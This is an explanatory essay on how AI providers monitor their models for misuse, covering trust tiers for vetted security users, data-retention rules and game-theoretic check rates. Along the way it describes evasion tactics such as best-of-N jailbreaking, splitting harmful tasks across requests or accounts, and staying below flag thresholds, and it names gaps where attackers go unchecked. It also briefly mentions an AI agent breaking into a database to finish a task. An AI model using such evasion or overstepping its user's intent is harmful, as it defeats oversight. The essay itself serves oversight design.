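# Trusted Users and Random Checks in Monitoring AI Services for Misuse

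## What do AI providers monitor, and what can a trusted user be excused from?

Companies that sell access to large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, monitor how customers use those models to catch misuse such as cyberattacks, fraud and work on weapons. Most customers intend no misuse, and many send material they must protect, such as health data, financial records and unpublished research. Monitoring everyone closely is therefore expensive and unwelcome to many customers.

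Providers can reduce how much they review in two ways. They can vet some users by checking who they are and what they do, then place those who pass in a *trust tier*, a class treated differently from ordinary users. They can also use *random checks*, which are reviews that happen at a set rate regardless of what the user has done. Airports and customs agencies have tried both methods. Trust tiers are vulnerable because attackers can learn who belongs to them and try to get in, while random checks fall mostly on innocent people.

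### The path of a single request

In October 2024, Anthropic gave its model Claude the ability to operate a computer. A customer can ask Claude, for example, to open a web page and click a button.

Requests and responses first pass through real-time filters called classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of a particular harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude that are prompted or specially trained for the job. Several run at once, each covering a different kind of violation. If a classifier's score suggests that a user is trying to produce spam or malware, the system can steer the response by adding to Claude's existing instructions. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the response altogether. A request to click a button would normally pass without intervention.

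The next layer of monitoring uses stored logs. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses from its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, for up to 30 days. Automated systems can then analyse many requests together, across sessions and sometimes across accounts. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and others through its Azure cloud service, scores patterns of use for signs of abuse. A large volume of severe content raises the score, as do repeated jailbreak attempts, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions. Anthropic compares an account's activity with typical usage, looking for changes such as sudden spikes, and checks its own records against outside reports of threats.

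Human review comes next, and only a small part of the traffic reaches it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy for its most capable models, states that by default none of the company's staff can read retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, for example when an automated system has flagged it, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. At Microsoft, AI models review content by default and people step in as necessary, so a human is often the second reviewer. People remain useful because they confirm real misuse and clear mistaken flags, as Anthropic noted in 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

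The last step is enforcement. Anthropic issues warnings and, in severe cases, closes the account. Microsoft can slow or suspend a customer's access. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also lists referral to law enforcement as a common response to severe misuse.

### Misuse that shows only across many requests

A single click on a button reveals little about the customer's purpose. The customer may be testing a website or running a click farm, an operation that defrauds advertisers by generating false clicks on their adverts. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) used this case to explain why Anthropic needed something besides classifiers. A classifier gives each interaction a score, but one fraudulent click gets the same score as one honest click, and thousands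 of harmless scores still add up to a harmless total.

Their remedy has two steps. A language model first condenses each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world effects. A model can process hundreds of these summaries at once, so a second pass combines them, usually for one user at a time, into a report on the overall pattern of use, with a grade for potential harm and citations to representative interactions. Human reviewers read the report first and, if they agree that it points to a violation, read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts.

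Anthropic's own staff compared a set of first-step summaries with the original interactions, and judged 96 percent accurate enough to assess harm and 98 percent complete enough. Reports on a whole pattern of use are harder to grade because they rest on more inference, though Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice. The method also detected behaviour that nobody had specified in advance, including attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst behaviour it had found at that point was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces, so there was still little evidence of how well it worked against determined attackers.

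More serious misuse, like the click farm, can be visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get through. Attackers can also split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, or spread the steps over several accounts. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of a user who sends many queries within an hour about progressively more specific ways of exploiting software, without necessarily triggering a filter. When an account is stolen, the thief's requests may be ordinary in themselves and stand out only against what the account's owner usually does.

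All of this requires the provider, or someone else, to keep the data for a while. Anthropic concluded that it is not enough to analyse each interaction separately and then discard it, and since June 9, 2026 it has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, with some exceptions for eligible organisations. OpenAI accepts the premise, writing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that harmful intentions often become clear only when interactions are viewed together. The two companies have had to experiment with who holds the stored data and whether any of their own employees may read it.

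### Three different privileges

Vetting can buy a user three things, and much public argument runs them together.

*Reduced refusals* means that the model or the filters around it block fewer of the user's requests. A security specialist hired to simulate attacks on clients' systems needs this, because the model or its filters would often block such requests from an ordinary account.

Less storage means that the provider keeps less of what the user sends and receives. The fullest version is *zero data retention* (ZDR), a contract under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after answering. Banks and hospitals tend to want this even if they never ask a model anything dangerous.

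Less review means fewer automated systems or people examine what the user does. A customer might accept 30 days of encrypted storage but object only to a stranger reading the contents.

A *monitoring exemption* excuses a user from logging, later analysis or human review. It doesn't necessarily reduce how often the service refuses the user's requests. Microsoft handles the two separately, with one application form for customers who want to weaken or switch off content filters and another for those who want to modify abuse monitoring. OpenAI also separates storage from review. Besides ZDR, its options include one in which it stores encrypted content that its staff do not read unless the law requires it, and another in which it may store content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

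Under ZDR, filters still check each request as it arrives. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under such contracts, but ordinarily not the text that produced them. A Microsoft customer with modified abuse monitoring is exempt from storage and human review, but AI models may still examine prompts and responses as they pass through. If those models detect severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on or risk losing access. Whatever contract a customer has, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review them.

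Under the older form of these contracts, ZDR customers are exempt from analysis across requests. The click farm would pass every remaining check. Microsoft also warns that its abuse detection may be less accurate without human review.

The distinction matters for risk because trusting a user in one respect can be a reason to scrutinise them more in another. A user with reduced refusals can do more damage, and in its 2025 report the Frontier Model Forum suggested that developers might combine access controls with monitoring, particularly for users whose standard safeguards they have relaxed. The Forum allowed an exception for people who handle sensitive or classified information, for whom strict access control without detailed monitoring might suit better. That exception is hard to avoid in practice, but it relies heavily on vetting. If a user has both reduced refusals and a monitoring exemption,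 there is little left to reveal a vetting mistake. The Forum notes that vetting can fail because applicants fabricate credentials, people change employers, and legitimate organisations have dishonest insiders.

### What is scarce, and how to measure a check

Real-time filters can run on every request, so a provider doesn't need to choose which users they cover. Anthropic's classifiers have to handle trillions of tokens. The cheapest filters are linear probes, small classifiers that use calculations the model already performs and add almost no delay. A separately trained classifier costs more. Prompting a general language model to judge each exchange usually costs more still, and the total rises with every request. A provider has reason to be sparing with reviews in which a model works through a user's whole history, as in the click-farm example.

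Human reviewers' time is even more limited. The Frontier Model Forum calls manual review inherently slow and difficult to scale, and also raises the loss of privacy when reviewers see what users write. Sumers and colleagues made both objections to having people read traffic that no classifier had flagged. Random checks limit how much costly model review and reviewer time a provider uses, and how much it intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing to attract attention.

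The *check rate* is the probability that a given request, session or account is reviewed. The *detection rate* is the probability that a check finds misuse when it is present. A *false alarm* is a check that flags legitimate use. If a provider reviews 5 percent of sessions at random and each review has an 80 percent chance of finding misuse, a random check has a 4 percent chance (0.05 × 0.80) of exposing any given session of misuse. A provider can raise the detection rate by treating more activity as suspicious, but this also produces more false alarms, which can overwhelm reviewers when misuse is rare.

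The effect of a check rate depends on whether the provider samples requests or accounts. Suppose a click farm's account sends 200 requests. If the provider reviews 1 percent of all requests, each drawn independently, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one of the 200 is reviewed, but the reviewer will probably see one click on one button and move on. If the provider instead draws 1 percent of accounts and examines each one's full history, the click farm has a 99 percent chance of not being drawn, but very little chance of passing as a website tester if it is. A provider that has promised to store nothing cannot review an account's history, though it can still check requests at random as they arrive.

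Providers already sample user content, though usually after they suspect misuse. Microsoft may sample a customer's prompts and responses once its systems detect signs of abuse, and Anthropic's reviewers read a random sample after a report points to a violation. Neither is a random check in the sense used here, because users who raise no suspicion are never sampled. OpenAI comes closer. For one of its API services, it may retain "a sample of requests" as well as flagged content for automated safety review.

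### Four possible arrangements

A provider that runs its real-time filters on every user must still decide who gets the more expensive kinds of review. The table lists four ways to decide. The fourth uses a *minimum check rate*, the lowest rate at which any user can be checked, however trusted.

| Arrangement | Who undergoes costly review | How an attacker might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone checked alike | Anyone whose activity raises a flag, under the same rules for all | Stay below the level that raises a flag |
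| Vetted users exempt | Only users outside the trust tier | Join the trust tier, or steal an account in it |
| Everyone checked at random | Anyone, by chance, at one check rate | Misuse the service rarely and hope to escape the draw |
| Tiers with a minimum check rate | Everyone by chance, vetted users less often | Join the trust tier and face fewer checks, though never none |

Real systems combine these approaches. A provider can check accounts at random while still following up on flags, and it can set different check rates for customers who are sensitive about data storage and for users whose requests the model refuses less often.

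The four arrangements differ most when an attacker knows the rules and who is exempt, but cannot know which sessions will be randomly checked. How well each arrangement limits such an attacker has to be weighed against the burden it places on the provider and its honest users, and against whose consent it needs. Many of the regulated businesses that Anthropic consulted in 2026 wanted protection against cyberattacks and were willing to have automated systems analyse their traffic, but they wanted any human review of flagged material to be done by their own employees.

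## How do AI providers treat vetted users today?

Anthropic and OpenAI both vet people who work in computer security and reduce refusals for those who pass. Both companies also spent much of 2026 working out how banks, hospitals and law firms could use their strongest models without the provider keeping sensitive records. The companies use one test for reducing refusals and another for limiting data retention, and some customers want both privileges.

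### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

A security tester may need working exploit code to find out whether a software flaw is dangerous, and an attacker would ask for the same code. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a scheme under which the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models refuse fewer requests from such testers. The scheme had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three trust tiers.

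| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, and building the tools for them | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | 25 |

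An individual applying for Anthropic's Defense Access must provide a government photo ID and describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A company's in-house red team, which attacks its own employer's systems, must show that the company takes security seriously. It can do this with a current certificate under a recognised security standard or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply some proof of skill, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report.

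A well-known specialist testing firm needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and redacted proof of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, and warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

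Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to its most capable model, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Those organisations move into the Specialized tier without a new review for current models.

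Anthropic also sets security conditions, because a thief could steal a password from a company that has passed vetting. At the Defense level, users must log in with a second proof of identity besides a password, and the organisation must replace its API keys, the codes that identify its software, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. Red teams also need company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on staff. Applicants attest to these controls themselves, though Anthropic's software enforces a few of them. For example, it does not activate a workspace whose key settings break the rules.

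The privilege has other limits. It relaxes only the cybersecurity filters, so a member who asks about dangerous biology faces the same safeguards as anyone else. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in every tier. Approval covers work on the member's own systems, and a firm that wants to use Claude on behalf of clients must apply again for each service. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let a member's customers prompt the model directly. Such products would extend the privilege to people nobody has vetted.

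Some grounds for refusal are unrelated to the applicant's honesty. Anthropic may refuse an organisation because of the legal environment it operates in or the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, according to an October 2026 version of the *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which affects fairness as well as risk.

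Members accept closer monitoring in return for fewer refusals. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the programme, and by default requires that people be able to review what its automated systems flag. The retention requirement applies even to Claude Opus 5.5, which has no general retention rule. A bank that uses Opus 5.5 under zero data retention (ZDR) would therefore normally have to accept data storage for the staff it enrols.

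### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Trusted Access, which some of its support pages call Trusted Access for Cyber. It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches, and individuals aged 18 or over can apply. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Only organisations can apply for Red, although a few individuals have access as exceptions.

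The benefit of a tier depends on the model, so an approved user can lose it by switching to a newer one. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and some other older models. On the newer GPT-6 Astra, it does so only if the user's organisation also has Red approval. On GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer still, only Red approval reduces refusals. For GPT-6 Cyber, the latest of OpenAI's models built specifically for cybersecurity, an organisation needs a further approval on top of Red.

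Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding application, users must then also turn it on for the request, since it is off by default. The standard filters therefore still apply to a vetted user's activity outside security work. Anthropic gets a similar result by having administrators assign its tiers to separate workspaces or roles.

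OpenAI publishes a shorter account of its vetting than Anthropic does. It may ask applicants about their organisation, their security expertise and the work they plan. It considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A large contract does not guarantee admission. Admission does not include ZDR, which requires separate approval from OpenAI.

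### The dispute over 30 days of storage

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule drew attention from customers who would hardly have noticed either vetting scheme, such as a bank that wanted Claude to summarise loan files. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, when the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and is open to ordinary customers, while Mythos is restricted. Anthropic calls these and their successors covered models. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed three versions of Fable and three of Mythos.

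The rule changed nothing for most users, because Anthropic already stored conversations from consumers and from businesses on standard terms. It affected organisations with ZDR contracts, which could still use other Claude models as before but had to accept storage to use the strongest ones. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

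Regulated businesses objected to the data retention requirement. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the European Union's data protection law. Anthropic gave a milder account, reporting that these customers generally understood the security case but found retention difficult in practice. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts. Many of these customers also wanted their own employees to do any human review, because rules restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

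On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across many interactions while leaving zero data retention (ZDR) in place. Only early customers were testing it at the time. In its announcement, OpenAI said that the providers of some recent models required customers to let them retain sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explicitly compared OpenAI's system with Anthropic's requirement.

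Anthropic responded on September 1 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), announced alongside Fable 5.1. More than 100 customers helped design it, and Anthropic consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The Stack reported that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but can store it in their own cloud accounts. CX Today's headline, which described Anthropic as dropping its retention requirement, was less exact.

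EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1, and later extended it to 5.2. The arrangement covers customers' own internal business applications. Real-time filters and enforcement still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. The concession is awkward because Anthropic had argued in June that checking each interaction separately was not enough for models this capable, yet from September it let selected customers use them with little beyond those checks.

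Anthropic began to replace the temporary arrangement in late November, when it opened EFS as a public beta, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. The beta is not a general release, and Anthropic still checks whether each organisation is eligible. OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical white paper at the same time. By November, OpenAI listed it among the API settings, with a setup guide, and referred customers to an appendix of the white paper. Private Safety Processing covers business and API customers but not consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out.

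### Who stores the data, and who sees a flag?

Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's login and spends a week using Claude to prepare a cyberattack, a little each day, with no single request that looks alarming. Anthropic wanted stored data partly because of this kind of theft. Under ordinary ZDR, no person or system reviews the week's requests together. Under the 30-day rule, if the bank buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic stores the text, so automated systems can flag the pattern and an approved reviewer can follow it up.

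With EFS, the same week goes as follows:

1. Claude answers each request, and the real-time filters run as before.
2. The prompts and responses go into storage in the bank's own cloud account. The bank holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps a log of it. Anthropic and the cloud company retain no copy once the transfer is complete.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for stolen credentials and for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, among other signs of serious misuse.
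4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can collect it from storage or feed it into the software it already uses for security alerts.
5. The team looks up the conversations in the bank's own records, recognises the theft and shuts the thief out.

Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the same monitoring can also catch an AI agent that exceeds its user's intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database to finish a task. In that case, the customer may have no human culprit to find.

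Private Safety Processing is similar until a flag appears. The customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. In August OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI would store the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff see none of the content unless the customer chooses to share some, perhaps to appeal a suspension.

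| Arrangement | Where the content sits | Who holds the keys | Who learns of a flag | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR | Nowhere, once the model has answered | No stored content to encrypt | The provider, from filters on single requests | The provider |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule, buying direct | Anthropic's storage | Anthropic, though eligible customers can add their own | Anthropic | Anthropic |
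| EFS | The customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer | The customer's security team |
| Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Infrastructure the customer controls | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI by category and severity | The customer and OpenAI |

The last two columns matter most when the customer is the attacker. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its account, so an alert to the bank is useful. A front company set up to misuse Claude would ignore the alert or learn from it. OpenAI would at least know that something serious had happened at such a company and could suspend it. In its announcement of EFS, Anthropic says that flags go directly to the customer, but not whether it also receives a signal it could act on. Vetting the customer is essential if the design relies on the customer's good faith.

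Even when a customer is honest, someone has to handle the alerts. Under EFS, the customer's own staff do this, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observed. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made the same point about OpenAI's system in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), saying that the work of investigation moves to the customer rather than disappearing. In August, Gogia saw Anthropic as wanting enough content to investigate a case and OpenAI as satisfied with holding only the alert. Eight days later, EFS removed much of that difference.

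In both systems, the provider's software still reads the text to find patterns in it, but the provider promises that no employee will. Customers could verify that promise partly through technical means. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposed combining encryption with confidential computing, in which hardware seals off data while a program works on it, and remote attestation, in which a machine proves to an outsider which software it is running. Tetali argued that such tools give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but also listed unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. After an update, the software running may no longer be the version the customer checked.

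After written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw a particular customer's ZDR for a given model and move that customer to encrypted storage without routine human review. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead store flagged content for people to review. A customer may therefore be exempt from monitoring for one model but not for another.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

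The 30-day rule also applies to the many businesses that use Claude through a cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. Microsoft customers set retention for a whole Azure subscription, so Anthropic tells those with zero data retention to open a second subscription for the covered models.

EFS gives the cloud companies a larger role in monitoring. On Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards itself and all the data stays inside its environment, so the customer relies on Amazon or Google for monitoring as well as storage. Support for Microsoft's service was still to come when the public beta opened, according to Pogorelec.

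OpenAI offers a setting called modified abuse monitoring, the same name Microsoft uses for its exemption. OpenAI's version keeps a customer's prompts and responses out of the logs it uses to detect abuse, with rare exceptions for images and files. The customer can still use features that store data for other purposes, such as saved conversations. Zero data retention (ZDR) also turns off some of that storage. OpenAI makes customers with either setting responsible for their users' compliance with its policies.

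Vetted security professionals get stricter terms on these platforms. Under the ordinary rule, when a customer uses Fable on Google's platform, the retained data stays with Google. To use the Cyber Verification Program there, which reduces refusals, the customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location, so a second company can see the traffic.

### Holding both privileges

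Vetting for reduced refusals usually brings more monitoring, while exemption from storage depends on other grounds. When Anthropic offers EFS and temporary ZDR, it refers to organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it hard to let Anthropic hold their data, so the test is one of need. A hospital may pass it without showing how carefully it supervises its staff, and an independent researcher with an excellent record may have no such obligations to cite. In practice the exemptions go mainly to large or regulated businesses, while an individual with Defense Access on a consumer plan gets reduced refusals but still has their data stored.

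An organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use the Cyber Verification Program under zero data retention (ZDR), on all the programme's models, for internal work. A bank's red team could then ask Claude for attack tools and get fewer refusals, while Anthropic kept no text and ran no analysis across requests. The remaining safeguards would be the original vetting, the account security rules, the limit on users and whatever the filters still block.

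Anthropic normally requires human review of automated flags for programme members, but Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support it. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who already have a retention exemption, so an organisation on Bedrock must be excused from monitoring before it can get reduced refusals. Once EFS becomes available to Bedrock customers, Anthropic plans to admit them through it, which would restore automated analysis across requests.

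OpenAI has closed this gap for its most specialised model. An organisation approved for GPT-6 Cyber can use it in a project with ZDR only after setting up Private Safety Processing for that project. It must also restrict access to approved network addresses. OpenAI publishes no such condition for Daybreak on other models. It says only that trusted access and ZDR are separate, so a customer could apparently have both without any analysis across interactions.

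The GPT-6 Cyber rule combines the two privileges more cautiously, because an automated system still monitors the pattern of use while the customer keeps its data private. The rule's effectiveness depends on how well that system works, and neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

### Random sampling

No provider's published rules describe a random check of vetted users at a stated rate. The closest is a sample of requests that OpenAI may keep from its Decisions API, a service for developers, but OpenAI does not state the sample's size or describe it as random. For customers whose stored data OpenAI staff do not read, the Decisions API follows the same policy as OpenAI's main API, so some customers exempt from human review may still have requests sampled for automated review.

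Anthropic's procedures all begin with a flag, so if the automated systems miss a slow, careful attacker, nobody has a reason to look. Under EFS, the customer holds both the records and the keys, so its own staff could fill this gap by reading a few unflagged conversations each week. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists such a review among its conditions.

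## How often must a provider check to deter misuse?

A provider that checks its users at random has to choose a check rate that it can afford and that makes misuse unprofitable. Game theorists have studied this choice since the early 1960s in models called inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

The earliest models concerned arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons leaving an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Unlike faults in an ordinary factory, treaty violations are deliberate, and a country that wants to cheat will try to arrange them so that the sample misses them.

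The inspector should choose the time of an inspection at random. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use in three weeks. The country will cheat in exactly one of those weeks, and it can see whether the inspector has already come. If the inspector always comes in the first week, the country cheats in the second. If the inspector picks the week at random, the chance of catching the violation is one in three whichever week the country chooses, and the country gains nothing by waiting.

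An AI provider has no fixed quota of checks, though each one uses resources. Its aims are otherwise much like those of inspectors in general, who, according to Avenhaus's *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), want to deter violations and, if one happens anyway, to detect it with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible.

### The game between a user and a provider

The simplest version has one user, who decides whether to misuse the service, and one provider, which decides whether to check that user. Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. Five quantities matter:

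- *g* is the user's gain from misuse that no check finds. In the example below it is 10.
- *L* is the penalty, which a user pays on top of losing the gain when a check finds the misuse. Here it is 90.
- *d* is the detection rate, here 0.5.
- *c* is the cost of one check to the provider, here 1.
- *H* is the harm from misuse, here 1,000. Detection prevents it.

The table gives the average result for each side.

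| | Provider checks | Provider does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **User misuses the service** | User: *g* − *d*(*g* + *L*) = −40. Provider: −*c* − (1 − *d*)*H* = −501 | User: *g* = 10. Provider: −*H* = −1,000 |
| **User complies** | User: 0. Provider: −*c* = −1 | User: 0. Provider: 0 |

The −40 in the first cell is an average. Half the time the check finds the misuse, and the user ends up 90 worse off. The other half it finds nothing, and the user keeps the gain of 10.

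No cell of this table is stable. If the provider always checks, the user complies. But if the user always complies, the provider saves money by not checking. The user can then misuse the service safely, which makes checking worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that give the other side no reason to prefer either choice.

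The provider's probability is the check rate, *p*. Misuse brings the user *g*, and each check takes away *d*(*g* + *L*) on average, so misuse is worth *g* − *p* × *d*(*g* + *L*). This equals zero, the value of complying, when

*p* = *g* / (*d*(*g* + *L*)) = 10 / (0.5 × 100) = 20 percent.

The user's probability is the violation rate, *q*. A check costs *c* and prevents harm of *dH* if the user is misusing the service, so on average it prevents *q* × *dH*. The provider has no reason to prefer checking or not checking when

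*q* = *c* / (*dH*) = 1 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2 percent.

For a million such users, the provider would make 200,000 checks. About 2,000 users would misuse the service, and the checks would find about 200 of them.

Few providers could afford to have people read the histories of a fifth of their users. Raising the detection rate to 80 percent would lower the required check rate to 12.5 percent and the violation rate to 0.125 percent. The required check rate also falls if misuse takes many sessions. Suppose an attacker needs ten sessions to obtain the gain of 10, the provider selects each session for checking independently, and each check of one of those ten has the same 50 percent chance of exposing the scheme in time. Checking 2.1 percent of sessions is then enough to deter the attacker. The click farm described earlier is an exception, because only a review of the whole account is likely to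 expose it.

### When the penalty is too small

If the provider's only sanction is to close the account, and a banned user can open another one in a few minutes, the penalty might be 2 instead of 90. The required check rate becomes 10 / (0.5 × 12), or 167 percent, which is impossible. Even if the provider checked this user every time, the user would still gain an average of 4 from misuse.

Checking can deter this user only if the penalty *L* is at least *g*(1 − *d*)/*d*, which is 10 in the example. The provider could instead improve its checks, but with a penalty of 2 it would need a detection rate of at least 83 percent, even if it checked everyone.

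The provider would still have good reason to check, because each check costs 1 and prevents an average of 500 in harm. But the checks would only stop misuse in progress, and every tempted user would keep trying. The provider needs to make bans harder to escape before it worries about the exact check rate. Verifying users' identities does that to some extent. Someone who has given Anthropic or OpenAI their real name and employer has more to lose from a ban than someone with a throwaway email address, so vetting can deter misuse even when it fails to identify dishonest applicants. It doesn't deter a thief using somebody else's account, who loses almost nothing when the provider closes it.

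### Why heavier penalties may not reduce misuse

If the provider in the example raises the penalty from 90 to 190, the required check rate falls from 20 percent to 10 percent. The violation rate stays at 0.2 percent, because *L* does not appear in the formula for *q*.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived this result for drivers and traffic police, and argued that much of the economics of crime had missed it. Drivers who treat the chance of meeting the police as fixed, like the chance of rain, are making a mistake, because the police respond to how much people speed. Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaves as if he were alone until he finds a footprint.

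Heavier fines make drivers slow down at first. The police then find fewer speeders and cut their patrols. Drivers notice, and speeding returns to its old level with fewer police on the road. Tsebelis showed that the same happens when a government rewards people for obeying the law. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) calls this the strategic incentive effect, meaning that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

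By the same logic, a provider reduces misuse by changing its own incentives. If it halves the cost of a check, the violation rate halves too. If the possible harm doubles, the violation rate also halves, because the provider has more reason to check and users must misuse the service less often to keep it indifferent between checking and not checking. The expected harm in this second case stays the same, which is a reason to be wary of taking the model literally.

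Critics replied that the game was too simple. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argued that it should allow for repeated encounters, and the debate also covered whether two players are enough. Repeated encounters allow bargains, such as one in which a person stays honest as long as the inspector keeps to some condition. A provider that stops reviewing a long-standing customer is making such a bargain. It should hold only if the customer values the relationship more than a single large gain and the provider can find out about a breach.

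Real inspectors also outlast most of the people they inspect. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) modelled one such inspector facing a population of short-sighted would-be criminals, and treated the inspector's task as planning over time. An AI provider is in a similar position because it can consider how this month's checks will affect next year's users.

Tsebelis defended the result partly by showing that the players don't need to be very clever. If drivers and police simply repeat whatever has recently worked better, they reach the same equilibrium. He also pointed to a 1978 review that found too little evidence to confirm that harsher penalties deter crime. This finding supports him only weakly, since a real effect can be hard to measure, particularly when governments raise penalties because crime is rising.

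When applied to AI providers, the argument is weakest at the step where the police cut their patrols. A provider whose policy fixes the check rate at 20 percent will not lower it after a month with little misuse. If the penalty then rises to 190, a user who misuses the service loses 10 on average, so heavier penalties do deter misuse.

### Announcing the check rate

The literature calls this kind of fixed policy *commitment* or inspector leadership. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) assumed that the inspector can announce the probabilities in advance. The other side has already promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to break its word. AI users are in a similar position because they have accepted terms of service that forbid misuse. The handbook survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) found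 that leadership applies naturally to inspection.

Suppose the provider commits to checking 21 percent of users, just above the rate at which users are indifferent between complying and misusing the service. A user who misuses the service then loses 0.5 on average, so a user who weighs the odds complies. The provider loses about 0.2 per user to checks and suffers no harm. If it doesn't commit to a rate, it loses 2 per user, with 0.2 still going to checks and 1.8 coming from harm that the checks fail to prevent.

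The check rates are almost identical whether or not the provider commits to a rate, but users have different reasons to comply. Without commitment, users know that the provider would stop checking if everyone complied, so a little misuse has to persist to keep it checking. A provider that has committed to a rate would keep checking even without any misuse.

Commitment also removes the penalty paradox. With a heavier penalty, the provider can announce a lower checking rate and still deter everyone who weighs the odds. The table changes only the penalty and keeps the other figures from the example.

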